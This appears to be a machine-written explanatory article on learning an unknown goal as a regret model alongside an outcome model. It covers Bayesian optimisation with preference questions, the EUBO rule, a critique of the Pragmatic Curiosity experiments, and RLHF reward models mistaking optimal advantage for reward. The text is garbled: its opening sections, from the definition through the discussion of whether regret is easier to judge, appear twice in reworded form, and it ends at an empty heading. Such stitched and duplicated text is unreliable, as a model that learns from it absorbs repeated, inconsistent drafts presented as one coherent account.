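# Learning an Unknown Goal as a Regret Model Alongside a Predictive Model

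## What it means to learn a goal as regret

Learning a goal as regret is a way for an agent to make decisions when its user has not specified what they want in a form a program can use. The agent builds two models from data. One predicts the result of each action. The other estimates regret, which is how far each result falls short of what the user wants. The agent usually learns this second model by showing the user two results and asking which is better. The approach combines earlier work on Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good designs when every trial is slow or expensive, and preference learning, which infers what people value from their choices.

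For example, in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) had a learning program place local power sources on a standard 30-node test power grid. Ten numbers describe each plan. A simulator rates the plan on cost, on how evenly voltage reaches the whole network (fairness), on service to designated priority sites, and on the share of simulated disturbances in which every voltage stays within its safe range (resilience). A grid designer would struggle to say how much money a point of resilience is worth, but can often compare the results of two plans and say which one they would build. The experiment used a formula in place of a designer: fairness, minus cost, plus twice the priority service, plus resilience. The program was told which plan in each comparison scored higher, but not the scores themselves.

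### Predicting outcomes and judging them

The outcome model f takes an action, here a plan, and predicts its outcome, here the four ratings. The regret model g takes an outcome and returns one number, the estimated shortfall. Finding a good plan means finding an action x for which g(f(x)) is small.

The agent needs both models to choose a plan. With only f, it could predict that a plan costs little and fails in one disturbance out of ten, but it would have no grounds for building or rejecting it. With only g, it would know what sort of grid the designer likes, but not which ten numbers produce one. The agent can correct f with a simulation or a physical trial, but it can improve g only when somebody answers a question.

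An agent could skip the split and learn straight from plans to preferences. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, argue against this. Separate models can predict better, they write, and the agent can ask about hypothetical outcomes while a slow experiment is still running. (Their g measures how good an outcome is, so they maximise g(f(x)) where Li and colleagues minimise it.)

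### Regret, utility and reward

Li and colleagues define regret relative to a desired reference. A regret function assigns every outcome a number, zero or more, that approaches zero for the outcomes the user wants and grows as outcomes fall further short of them. If the reference is the best possible outcome, regret is the distance from that optimum. If it is a target set, such as all grids whose voltages stay inside a given band, every grid inside the band has zero regret, and regret varies only among grids outside it. A safety specification works similarly, with regret measuring how badly an outcome violates it.

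In economics, utility measures how good an outcome is, with higher numbers being better. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, reward is a number the agent collects at each step and tries to maximise in total. When the reference is the best outcome, regret is the best utility minus the utility obtained. If the best plan is worth 10 and another is worth 7, the second has a regret of 3. The plan with the lowest expected regret then also has the highest expected utility, because subtracting utility from a fixed number only reverses the ranking. Using a target set as the reference does more than reverse the ranking, because it treats all outcomes that are good enough as equal. Regret can also apply to a whole stretch of behaviour instead of a single outcome.

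### Whether a shortfall is easier to judge

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the difficulty of designing a reward function that reliably produces the right behaviour in a complex real-world task. Lin and colleagues note that decision-makers often cannot state a complete trade-off between outcomes. Li and colleagues present regret as less demanding for the user, who only has to recognise how a given outcome misses what they want, rather than value every possible outcome in advance. Distinctions that don't affect the goal can be ignored.

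That is plausible, but it combines two claims. A full regret model measured from the best outcome contains exactly as much information as a full utility function, since an outcome's regret is just the best outcome's utility minus its own. Calling the quantity regret therefore saves nothing. Any saving has to come from a coarser reference, such as a target set, or from the form of the question. Someone can answer "which of these two do you prefer?" with no reference in mind, so it is not really a question about shortfall. Li and colleagues' experiments cannot show whether people find regret easier to judge, because formulas generated all the answers.

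*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments over a variety of tasks in which people's numerical scores were often much noisier per answer than their comparisons.

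## What it means to learn a goal as regret

Learning a goal as regret is an approach to decision-making for agents whose users have not specified what they want in a form a program can use. The agent learns two models from data. One predicts the result of each action, and the other estimates regret, which is how far each result falls short of what the user wants. The agent usually learns the regret model by showing the user two results and asking which is better. The approach combines two older methods, Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good designs when every trial is slow or expensive, and preference learning, which infers what people value from their choices.

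In *Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026), for example, a learning program chose where to place local power sources on a standard 30-node test grid. Ten numbers described each plan, and a simulator rated it on cost, fairness (how evenly voltage reaches the whole network), service to designated priority sites, and resilience (the share of simulated disturbances in which every voltage stays within its safe range). A real grid designer would struggle to say how much money a point of resilience is worth, but can often say which of two plans they would build after seeing the results of both. The experiment replaced the designer with a formula that scored each plan as fairness, minus cost, plus twice the priority service, plus resilience. The program was told only which plan in each comparison scored higher, not the scores themselves.

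### Predicting outcomes and judging them

The outcome model f takes an action, here a plan, and predicts its outcome, here the four ratings. The regret model g takes an outcome and returns one number, the estimated shortfall. Finding a good plan means finding an action x for which g(f(x)) is small.

The agent needs both models to choose a plan. With only f, it could predict that a plan costs little and fails in one disturbance out of ten, but would have no grounds for building or rejecting it. With only g, it would know what sort of grid the designer likes, but not which ten numbers produce one. The models also learn from different sources, f from simulations or physical trials and g only from people's answers to questions.

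An agent could skip the split and learn straight from plans to preferences. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, argue against this. Separate models can predict better, they write, and the agent can ask about hypothetical outcomes without waiting for a slow experiment to finish. (Their g measures how good an outcome is, so they maximise g(f(x)) where Li and colleagues minimise it.)

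### Regret, utility and reward

Li and colleagues define regret relative to a desired reference. A regret function assigns every outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome is what the user wants and larger the further it falls short. If the reference is the best possible outcome, regret is the distance from that optimum. The reference can also be a target set, such as all grids whose voltages stay inside a given band. Every grid inside the band then has zero regret, and only grids outside it differ in regret. If the reference is a safety specification, regret measures how badly an outcome violates it.

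Utility is economists' measure of how good an outcome is. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, and reward is the number it collects at each step and tries to make as large as possible in total. When the reference is the best outcome, regret is the best utility minus the utility obtained. If the best plan is worth 10 and another is worth 7, the second has a regret of 3. The plan with the lowest expected regret is then also the plan with the highest expected utility, because regret subtracts utility from a fixed number. Using a target set as the reference does more than reverse the sign of utility, because it treats all outcomes that are good enough as equal. Regret can also be assigned to a whole stretch of behaviour instead of a single outcome.

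### Whether a shortfall is easier to judge

Writing a reward by hand is hard. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) starts from the difficulty of designing one that reliably produces the right behaviour in a real task, and Lin and colleagues note that decision-makers often cannot state a complete trade-off between outcomes. Li and colleagues offer regret as a less demanding alternative. The user only has to recognise how a given outcome misses what they want, rather than value every possible outcome in advance, and distinctions that don't affect the goal can be ignored.

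That is plausible, but it combines two claims: that regret takes less information to specify than utility, and that people find it easier to judge. A full regret model measured from the best outcome contains as much information as a full utility function apart from its zero point, so calling the quantity regret saves almost nothing. Any saving has to come from a coarser reference, such as a target set, or from the form of the question. Someone can answer "which of these two do you prefer?" with no reference in mind, so it isn't really a question about shortfall. Li and colleagues' experiments don't show whether people find regret easier to judge, because all the answers came from formulas.

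*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments with people on a variety of tasks, in which individual numerical scores were often much noisier than individual comparisons. But one comparison also conveys less information than one accurate score. The paper recommends trying both on a few items whose true values are known, and using comparisons if their noise is low enough.

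Whitfill and Slocum (2025) challenge the claim more strongly in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They accept that people are often unsure how to score an example, so they asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one chatbot response with another, over more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators reported that this took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than picking the better response. The figure is anecdotal and the payments were hypothetical, but it suggests that asking "how much better?" need not be prohibitively difficult, at least for short texts.

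### How an answer depends on regret

People slip and waver, so a learner needs a preference model: a formula for the probability of each answer given the person's goal. Both Lin and colleagues and Li and colleagues take theirs from Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, who begin with an ideal judge who always picks the better item. They then add a random error to each of the two values, drawn from a bell curve. In terms of regret, the person perceives g₁ plus one error and g₂ plus another, and picks whichever looks lower. If each error has standard deviation λ, the difference between them has standard deviation √2 λ, which gives the probit model:

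Pr(first preferred) = Φ((g₂ − g₁) / (√2 λ))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. If g₁ = 1, g₂ = 2 and λ = 1, the gap is 1. Dividing it by √2 gives about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the person picks the better outcome about three times in four. With no gap, the probability is one half. A gap of 2 raises it to about 0.92, as does halving λ while keeping the gap at 1.

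The logistic version, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, is Pr(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(g₁ − g₂)), which gives about 0.73 for the same pair.

Chu and Ghahramani remark in a footnote that the errors could follow any distribution, not just a bell curve. Later work loosens other assumptions. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the framework to people who cannot tell close options apart and to people with several conflicting utilities.

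### From answers to the next question

The learner needs a belief about g before it receives any answers. Chu and Ghahramani use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions that gives a best estimate and an uncertainty at every input. In the simplest form they describe, the correlation between the values at two inputs is strong when the inputs are close and fades with distance. An answer about two grid plans therefore also shifts the estimates for plans with similar results, but leaves the estimates for very different plans almost as uncertain as before.

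The posterior is the belief after seeing the data. Bayes' rule builds it by weighting each candidate function by the probability that function gives to the observed answers. With the probit formula, the posterior is no longer exactly a Gaussian process, so Chu and Ghahramani find the most probable set of values and fit a Gaussian around it. The outcome model f is simpler to update because a trial returns measured numbers, which don't have to be inferred from choices.

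To choose what to try next, the agent scores every candidate experiment or question with an acquisition rule and takes the one with the highest score. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the standard method for functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate, which works best on problems with fewer than 20 inputs. A Gaussian process models the unknown function, and an acquisition rule computed from it determines where to sample. Many such rules need only the process's mean and variance at each point, as *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) explains. They can give high scores to points that look good or to points about which little is known. After each trial, the agent updates the model and scores the candidates again. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) still presents this loop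 as the core of the method.

The score often includes information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty from making an observation. Suppose the grid designer cares mostly about either cost or resilience, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. If the designer makes no mistakes, their choice between a cheap, fragile plan and an expensive, robust one reveals which they care about, so the information gain is one bit. If they answer correctly only 76 per cent of the time, the gain drops to about a fifth of a bit. The gain is zero when one plan is both cheaper and more robust, because both kinds of designer would answer the same way. An agent with an unknown goal can seek information about both f and g, and Li and colleagues combine the two gains with predicted regret in one acquisition rule.

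### What comparisons leave open

Even unlimited answers do not fully determine g, because the probit and logistic formulas contain only the difference g₂ − g₁. Adding 5 to the regret of every outcome changes no probability. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) resolves this by requiring the values to sum to zero, while regret models set the best outcome's regret to zero. Both are conventions, and the second can mislead when zero is meant to represent an absolute standard. If every available plan breaks the safety specification, the comparisons can look exactly as they would if every plan met it. To learn which plans are acceptable, the agent has to ask a different question, such as whether the designer would accept a given plan at all.

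The unit is also undetermined. Multiplying every g and λ by ten leaves the probit probabilities unchanged, so comparisons determine gaps only relative to the person's noise. The learner also can't always place all outcomes on one scale. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code, and so provides no basis for comparing a good poem with a good program.

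Losing the sizes of the gaps is more serious. If the designer never errs, the answers give only a ranking. Suppose three grid outcomes, A, B and C, have regrets of 0, 1 and 10 under one goal and 0, 9 and 10 under another. An error-free designer would make the same choice between any two of them under either goal. Now suppose one plan delivers B for certain, while a second delivers A or C with equal chance. The second plan has an expected regret of 5 under both goals. The first has a regret of 1 under the first goal, which makes it the better plan, but 9 under the second, which makes it the worse one. Error-free comparisons of A, B and C can't show the agent which plan to choose. Skalse and colleagues conclude more generally that order alone is not enough to find the best course of action when chance affects the results. An agent still learning f faces this problem constantly, because it is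 uncertain which outcome any untried plan will produce.

Under the logistic model, a person errs more often when the gap between two options is small, so error rates reveal the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues prove that such noisy comparisons contain more information about the reward than perfect ones, but add that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, with each pair compared many times. Both conditions are hard to meet. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real preference datasets typically hold only one answer per pair. They also describe two corrections that nearly everyone would favour, one removing an obvious spelling error and the other removing dangerous medical advice. Because people favour both at the same rate, the logistic model treats them as equally important.

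*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), an economic study of inconsistent choice, identifies a related problem. Without further assumptions, choice data cannot uniquely determine how hard a comparison was. A designer who wavers between two grid plans may consider them nearly equal, or may find eight numbers hard to take in at once.

There are other ways to measure the gaps. Whitfill and Slocum ask directly for payment amounts. On unseen examples, their model trained on these answers predicted payments with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on choices alone, though it had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of answer that the test used. The classical method is to ask people to choose between gambles, such as B for certain or an even chance of A or C. If a person chooses consistently by expected utility, those answers determine their utility up to an added constant and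 a positive scale factor, which is enough for an agent to compare expected regrets.

In Li and colleagues' grid experiment, the simulated designer compared definite outcomes and never made a mistake, so its answers gave only the order of the outcomes. The learner fitted a probit model, which assumes mistakes. Any gap sizes it learned therefore came from the assumed noise and the smoothness of the Gaussian process.

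## Tests on design problems with a hidden preference

Researchers usually test these methods with a hidden formula in place of a person, as in the power-grid example, then use the same formula to score every design the agent tried. Such a test can show whether the agent finds good designs for a goal it had to infer, but its difficulty depends heavily on the formula.

### Asking in stages

Li and colleagues call their method Pragmatic Curiosity. Its direct predecessor is Bayesian optimisation with preference exploration, or BOPE, which Lin and colleagues designed for slow experiments with several outcomes. In one of their examples, an internet company runs a batch of A/B tests, giving different versions of a product to different groups of users, and then asks a data scientist which results are better. Lin and colleagues consider it inefficient to map the whole Pareto front, the set of designs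 on which no outcome can improve without another getting worse, because a decision-maker often cares about only one part of it.

BOPE alternates between questions and experiments. During a question stage, the decision-maker compares pairs of outcomes, which can be hypothetical, in one sitting, and the program uses each answer to choose the next pair. During an experiment stage, the program tests a batch of designs, typically in parallel. It chooses the batch with the largest expected improvement over the best design so far, averaging over its uncertainty about both the outcomes and the preference. After the last stage, the decision-maker looks at the outcomes of every tested design and picks one.

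### Which pair to ask about

If the questions stopped now, the program would offer the outcome with the highest expected utility. One more answer might change that offer, and Lin and colleagues define the value of a question as the expected rise in the utility of what the program would offer. This differs from information gain because a question can reveal a great deal about someone's preferences and still have no value if the program would make the same offer whatever the person replied.

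Computing the value directly is slow, because the program has to find the best offer after each possible answer to each candidate question. Lin and colleagues replace it with a simpler quantity, the expected utility of the best option (EUBO):

EUBO(y₁, y₂) = E[max{g(y₁), g(y₂)}]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two outcomes, g is the person's utility, and the average is over the program's current belief about g. The program asks about the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility.

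If the results of two grid plans each have an estimated utility of 5, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2, the better one is worth about 5.8 on average under a Gaussian belief. In a second pair, with estimates of 3 and a standard deviation of 4, the better one is worth about 4.6, so EUBO selects the first pair. A rule based only on information would rank the second pair at least as high, because there is more uncertainty about how those two compare. EUBO also favors uncertainty, but only among outcomes that might be valuable.

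Lin and colleagues prove that when people make no errors, a pair with the highest EUBO is also a question with the highest value. After any answer, the program can offer the outcome the person has just preferred, so asking about a pair leads to an offer worth at least that pair's EUBO. Any question leads to at most two different offers, one for each answer, and the EUBO of those two offers as a pair is at least as high as the expected utility that the question leads to. The best EUBO and the best expected offer are therefore equal. If people do make errors, the question chosen by EUBO is worth at most about 0.43λ less than the best error-free question, where λ is the size of the errors in the probit model.

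Questions about impossible outcomes can waste the person's time. For example, learning that a grid designer would like a free grid that never fails doesn't help them build one. To avoid such questions, the program draws a new plausible version of the outcome model from its posterior for each question and searches only among outcomes that this version could produce. As experiments accumulate, the versions differ less, and the questions concentrate on outcomes that real designs can achieve. Lin and colleagues also derive a rule that looks ahead to the next experiment. Existing methods for this kind of computation take several minutes per question, which is too long for a live session, so Lin and colleagues approximate it with a single random sample.

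### How the staged method performed

The main simulations used four design problems with four to seven inputs and three to nine outcomes. Some hidden preferences were linear or piecewise linear, while others imposed soft constraints or were based on distance from a design on the Pareto front. The simulated decision-maker chose the worse option 10 per cent of the time.

In the first experiment, the program tested 16 or 32 initial designs, then asked all its questions in a single stage. After every five answers, it named the design with the highest expected utility under its models, and Lin and colleagues scored that design with the true formula. Over 100 repetitions, EUBO limited to plausible outcomes did at least as well as every alternative on all four problems. A rule that chose questions to gain information about the preference, limited in the same way, did only slightly worse. EUBO did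 worse when it could ask about anything inside the smallest box containing all the achievable outcomes, because it asked too many questions about outcomes that no design could produce. The restriction to plausible outcomes therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice between EUBO and information gain.

A second experiment alternated three sessions of 25 questions with batches of new designs. EUBO came second only to a program given the true preference. It also beat a program that learned directly from designs to preferences without a separate outcome model. That supports modeling f and g separately, but the two programs also differed in another way, because the direct learner's questions were limited to outcomes already observed.

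Lin and colleagues then moved all 75 questions into one session after the first batch of designs. For the methods with separate models, the final utilities were not statistically different from those with three sessions. The direct learner did noticeably better with three sessions. A busy decision-maker could therefore answer all the questions in one session when the models are separate, at least if their preferences stay the same, as the simulated ones did. The result also weakens the case for learning everything jointly. If asking all the questions near the start lowers the final utility so little, mixing questions into every experiment can add little on these problems.

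### Removing the stages

Li and colleagues removed the stages. In each round, their program picks two designs, simulates both, and receives the hidden preference's ranking of the two outcomes. Each question requires two simulations, and the program doesn't use the hypothetical questions that BOPE allows between experiments. A separate Gaussian process models each outcome, and another, fitted to the comparisons, models the preference. The program refits all of them after every round. The simulated answers contained no errors.

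The vehicle-safety task has five inputs, the thicknesses of reinforced parts of a car's frame. The outcomes are the car's mass, its acceleration in a frontal collision (a proxy for injury to the occupants), and how far the crash pushes the toe-board into the cabin. In the penicillin task, the program sets seven conditions, such as temperature and feed rate, and the simulator returns yield, carbon dioxide and fermentation time. In both tasks, the hidden preference is the negative squared distance between the outcomes and a fixed target, so zero is a perfect score. The third task is the power grid, where the hidden preference is the weighted sum of four ratings.

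The runs lasted 80 rounds for vehicles, 100 for penicillin and 95 for the grid. Including the initial designs, the program simulated 165, 205 and 200 designs respectively. Li and colleagues list twenty seeds for each task, meaning twenty runs with different random starting points. For each seed, every method started from the same designs.

To choose the two designs, the full rule adds three terms with equal weight: expected information about outcomes, expected information about the preference, and the predicted preference for the better of the two designs. To see which terms matter, Li and colleagues removed some of them and also tried random designs. The table gives the true preference score of the best design found by the end of each run, averaged over runs, with its standard error. Higher scores are better.

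| Method | Vehicle safety | Penicillin | Energy allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random designs | −27,830 ± 143 | −335,000 ± 2,930 | −1.247 ± 0.238 |
| Information only | −27,660 ± 97 | −336,500 ± 1,930 | −1.826 ± 0.166 |
| Predicted preference only | −25,650 ± 0.9 | −337,200 ± 1,570 | −1.953 ± 0.289 |
| Predicted preference and preference information | −25,770 ± 83 | −336,400 ± 899 | 5.919 ± 0.070 |
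| Full rule | −25,740 ± 69 | −332,000 ± 3,300 | 5.859 ± 0.080 |

In the grid results, a program that only pursued its current estimate of the preference ended at −1.953, and one that only gathered information ended at −1.826. Both did worse than random designs. A program that pursued its estimate and also sought information about the preference scored 5.919. The first program probably settled early on a mistaken estimate of what the designer wanted. It then compared designs that all looked good under that estimate, so the answers did little to steer it toward other designs. The program that only gathered information was not rewarded for returning to good designs.

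Seeking information about outcomes made no visible difference. The full rule finished at 5.859, slightly below the version without that term. Li and colleagues also average the best score so far over the whole run, so methods that find good designs early score higher. On that measure, the difference between the full rule and the reduced one in the grid task was −0.33 (95 per cent interval −1.72 to 1.06). The intervals for the other two tasks also include zero. These experiments give good reason to seek information about the preference in one task, but they show no clear benefit in any of the three from also seeking information about outcomes.

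In the vehicle task, every method that pursued predicted preference did much better than choosing designs at random or for information alone. Adding the information terms made no measurable difference. In the penicillin task, the full rule had the highest average, but no difference was statistically clear. Its lead over random designs, averaged over the run, was 1,703, with an interval from −3,953 to 7,359. All four p-values were 1.000 after correction for multiple comparisons.

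### How many runs stand behind the grid result

The remaining checks are recalculations from the published figures and from public benchmark code, and Li and colleagues do not report them.

The reported p-values for the grid don't fit twenty runs. Li and colleagues compared methods seed by seed with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction and relative size of each paired difference. They then applied the Holm correction for four comparisons, which multiplies the smallest p-value by four. With five pairs that all favour the same method, the two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, and the corrected value is 0.250. The paper reports exactly this value for the full rule against random designs, information only and predicted preference only. With twenty pairs that all favoured the same method, the corrected value would be about 0.000008.

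The confidence intervals fit the same explanation. Averaged over the run, the full rule beats predicted preference alone by 4.216, with an interval from 3.398 to 5.033. With twenty pairs, that interval would imply a standard error of about 0.39. This is impossible, because the standard error of a difference can't be larger than the sum of the two methods' standard errors, which is 0.219 + 0.127 = 0.346. With five pairs, the implied standard error is about 0.29, which is possible. Either there were only five grid runs, or the paired test used only five of them.

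The most persuasive result in the set may therefore come from only a quarter of the stated number of runs. The main grid effect is still not in doubt, because the gap of nearly eight points is many times larger than the variation between runs, and with five pairs this test could not have produced a p-value below 0.05 however consistent the results were.

### What the hidden preferences rewarded

The vehicle score is the negative of the squared distance from the target, so a score of about −25,650 means that the best cars were about 160 units away. The target is a mass of 1,864.72, an acceleration of 11.82 and an intrusion of 0.29. The benchmark comes from BoTorch, an open-source Bayesian optimisation library, whose published formulas give a mass of about 1,704.6, an acceleration of about 10.6 and an intrusion of about 0.10 when every part is at its maximum thickness. That car is 160.2 units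 short of the target mass and scores about −25,653 in total. Acceleration and intrusion together account for less than two points of that score.

The hidden preference was therefore almost "make the car as heavy as possible". Mass increases linearly with each of the five thicknesses, so a program that has learned this pattern only has to increase them all. This explains why pursuing predicted preference was enough, and why the results varied so little between runs. Random designs also came fairly close, since their average score corresponds to a best car only about seven units lighter than the maximum.

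The target is a strange choice because its three numbers are exactly BoTorch's reference point for this benchmark. A reference point is a deliberately poor result, and researchers measure how much a set of designs improves on it. BoTorch's documentation describes this one as 1.1 times the nadir, which combines the worst value of each outcome on the Pareto front. Lin and colleagues also used distance from a target as one of their hidden preferences, but their target was on the front.

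Penicillin has a similar problem. The average scores correspond to distances of roughly 576 to 581. The carbon dioxide target is 57.6, so a process that emitted none would add only about 3,300 to a squared distance of 332,000. Yield can't account for much either. The simulator records it as a negative number and the target is 25.935, so a yield of 20 would add about 2,100. The rest almost certainly comes from fermentation time, with a gap of around 570 from its target of 935.5. The best and worst methods in the table differ by less than five units of distance.

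The penicillin target also matches the reference point that *Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) lists for this simulator. That paper describes its reference points as worse than every design on the Pareto front. *Multi-objective optimization via equivariant deep hypervolume approximation* (2022) uses different numbers, with a fermentation time of 514.7. If 514.7 is already a poor time, the processes that Li and colleagues' program found probably took about 365 units rather than about 1,500, and the hidden preference rewarded slower fermentation, even though Li and colleagues describe shorter batches as valuable. The simulator records yield as a negative number, so the target also corresponds to a yield of minus 25.9, which no process could achieve.

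The tests are still meaningful despite these two problems, because an agent that learns an odd goal from comparisons has still learned a goal. But both tasks were supposed to involve a trade-off between competing outcomes, and using squared distance in raw units removed most of it. A car's mass is in the thousands and its intrusion is less than one, so intrusion could hardly affect the answers. Dividing each outcome by its typical range before measuring distance would have given all three outcomes some influence, and a target on the Pareto front would have made the goal more realistic.

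The grid formula has no target and balances four outcomes, but they don't contribute equally. Resilience is a fraction, and fairness is normalised so that values near one are best. If both run from zero to one, together they can account for at most two of the nearly eight points that separate the successful methods from the unsuccessful ones, and priority service and cost must account for the rest.

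### One rule against several schedules

Li and colleagues also compared their full rule with four versions of BOPE on a task they call energy allocation. BOPE-I uses EUBO throughout. BOPE-II starts with EUBO and then switches to expected improvement, and BOPE-III does the reverse. BOPE-IV uses expected improvement throughout, with periodic questions about preferences. The first results column gives the best score at the end of the run, the second gives the best score so far, averaged over the run, and the third gives the score of the design the program selected in the last round.

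| Method | Final best | Average over run | Last selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic Curiosity | 7.0 ± 0 | 6.248 ± 0.216 | 5.4 ± 0.992 |
| BOPE-I | 6.9 ± 0.1 | 6.634 ± 0.142 | 5.1 ± 0.748 |
| BOPE-II | 6.3 ± 0.2 | 6.037 ± 0.213 | 4.6 ± 0.292 |
| BOPE-III | 6.0 ± 0.447 | 5.543 ± 0.465 | 4.3 ± 0.122 |
| BOPE-IV | 5.8 ± 0.339 | 5.595 ± 0.355 | 4.8 ± 0.406 |
| Random designs | 5.1 ± 0.187 | 4.6 ± 0.097 | 2.8 ± 0.374 |

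These scores aren't on the same scale as the earlier ones, so the 7.0 here can't be compared with the −1.953 from the first experiment. The full rule finished at 5.859 in the first grid experiment and at 7.0 here, while random designs went from −1.247 to 5.1. Better tuning can't explain the gain for random designs, because random search has no model to improve. A longer run probably can't either, since random designs already averaged 4.6 over the whole run in the second experiment. The simulator, the permitted designs or the scoring formula must have differed, but the published description of the task gives only one set-up.

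The number of runs is also in doubt here. Every average in the first and last columns is an exact tenth, although the paper prints most of the middle column's averages to three decimals. Five runs scored in half-point steps would produce that pattern, but twenty rarely would. For example, four runs ending at 7 and one at 6.5 give exactly BOPE-I's 6.9 ± 0.1.

Pragmatic Curiosity finishes 0.1 ahead of BOPE-I. Its standard error is zero, so all its runs ended with the same score, which looks like the maximum. If it is, the final score can't separate two methods that nearly always reach it, and speed is more informative. BOPE-I leads by about 0.39 on the average over the run, which reflects speed. That lead is only about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of runs vary independently, so the order could easily change with more data.

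BOPE-I uses the same rule from beginning to end, so it is also a poor example of a staged method. BOPE-II and BOPE-III switch rules partway through and finish at 6.3 and 6.0. Both also freeze a single sampled version of the outcome model at the switch, whereas BOPE-I keeps drawing new ones. Their lower scores could come from the switch, the frozen sample or expected improvement. BOPE-IV uses expected improvement throughout and has the weakest final result of the four. The comparison supports Li and colleagues' claim that a program can do well without a schedule for switching between learning and optimisation, but it doesn't show that their rule is better than EUBO, which did about as well without an explicit reward for information.

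### The best design found and the design an agent would choose

Most of these results measure the best design found so far. This measure suits BOPE as Lin and colleagues describe it, because the decision-maker reviews every tested design at the end. If the program has tested one excellent grid among 200, the designer can pick it out even if the program ranked it tenth.

An agent that has to act without that review can't rely on the designer to find the best grid. In Li and colleagues' tests, the hidden preference compares only the two designs within each round, so the agent has to trust its learned regret model to decide whether the winner of round 12 is better than the winner of round 70. The best-so-far score can't fall, even when that model is wrong. If an agent found an excellent design by luck, misjudged it and spent the rest of the run on worse ones, its score would stay the same.

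The last column of the table comes closer to measuring the agent's own choice. Pragmatic Curiosity's final selections averaged 5.4, against 7.0 for the best designs it had found. The standard error of the final selections was almost one point, so some runs ended on much poorer designs than others. Even the final selection isn't quite what the agent would build, because the selection rule still included the value of information in the last round. A more direct test would have the agent choose one final design with the information terms switched off, then score that design with the hidden preference. Lin and colleagues did essentially this in their single-stage experiment, when they scored the design their models predicted to be best. Random search's best designs averaged 5.1 but its last ones only 2.8, which shows how much the best-so-far measure depends on the number of attempts.

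## Regret-based preferences in training language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model that scores responses, usually with the logistic formula. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The language model acts as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. An action can be a whole response or a single token, which is a word or part of a word.

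### Optimal advantage mistaken for reward

The usual preference model assumes that people prefer whichever stretch of behaviour has the higher partial return, meaning the total reward it collects. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) ask what a learner ends up with if it assumes this but people actually choose by regret. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that regret fits human choices better.

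Let V\*(s) be the highest expected total reward from situation s, and Q\*(s, a) the expected total if the agent takes action a and then acts optimally. The optimal advantage is

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

It is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The regret of a stretch of behaviour is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed. Both preference models then have the same form:

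Pr(first preferred) = logistic(sum of h over the first − sum of h over the second)

Here h is a score for each step, and logistic(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If people's preferences depend on summed reward, fitting this formula makes h approximate reward. If their preferences depend on regret, the same code makes h approximate optimal advantage, and a developer who assumes partial return will mistake it for reward.

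Suppose a delivery robot is at a customer's door. It can hand over the parcel, which ends the task, or drive around the block and return, which loses one point. Handing over the parcel has an optimal advantage of 0, and driving around the block has −1. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest h, hands over the parcel. It needs no reinforcement learning to do this, because optimal advantage already accounts for everything that happens later.

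Even treating the exact optimal advantage as a reward leads to the right behaviour. No action scores above zero and the best one always scores zero, so the highest total is zero, and an agent reaches it only by taking a best action every time. The optimal advantage is also a heavily shaped reward, meaning that each immediate score already guides the agent towards the long-term goal. Knox and colleagues trained agents in 100 small grid worlds with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and found that they learned faster from a learned h than from the true reward.

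Problems arise when h is slightly wrong. The two stretches in a comparison have the same length, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predicted answers. If the robot's scores all rise by 2, handing over the parcel scores 2 and circling scores 1. A greedy agent still hands over the parcel, but an agent that maximises total reward circles forever, because it earns another point on each lap and can earn the 2 points for the parcel only once. Subtracting a constant can make an agent quit. For a robot that should keep patrolling, continuing might have an advantage of 0 and shutting down −10. If both fall by 1, the robot loses 11 points once by shutting down but a point at every step by patrolling, so it shuts down.

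Knox and colleagues' remedy is to treat the end of a task as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every step earns zero. Comparisons that include steps after the end tie the other scores to that zero. In 30 grid worlds, this brought the highest score in each situation closer to zero, though not all the way. According to the main text, it made a large difference to agents that used h as a reward and no noticeable difference to greedy ones. (The captions of two plots report the opposite, probably because someone swapped the labels.)

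Knox and colleagues then compared the two uses of h over 1,080 runs on 90 tiny grids, and performance differed in only 75. The agent that used h as a reward never finished if the learned scores along any loop, a route back to the same square, totaled more than zero, and it always finished if every loop totaled less than zero. From these totals and whether the task ought to end, they could predict which agent would do better in 73 of the 75 runs.

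The mistake was therefore harmless about 93 per cent of the time. But these grids had at most ten squares, and the regret formula generated every answer, so the runs don't test whether people answer by regret.

### Whether chatbots already learn advantage

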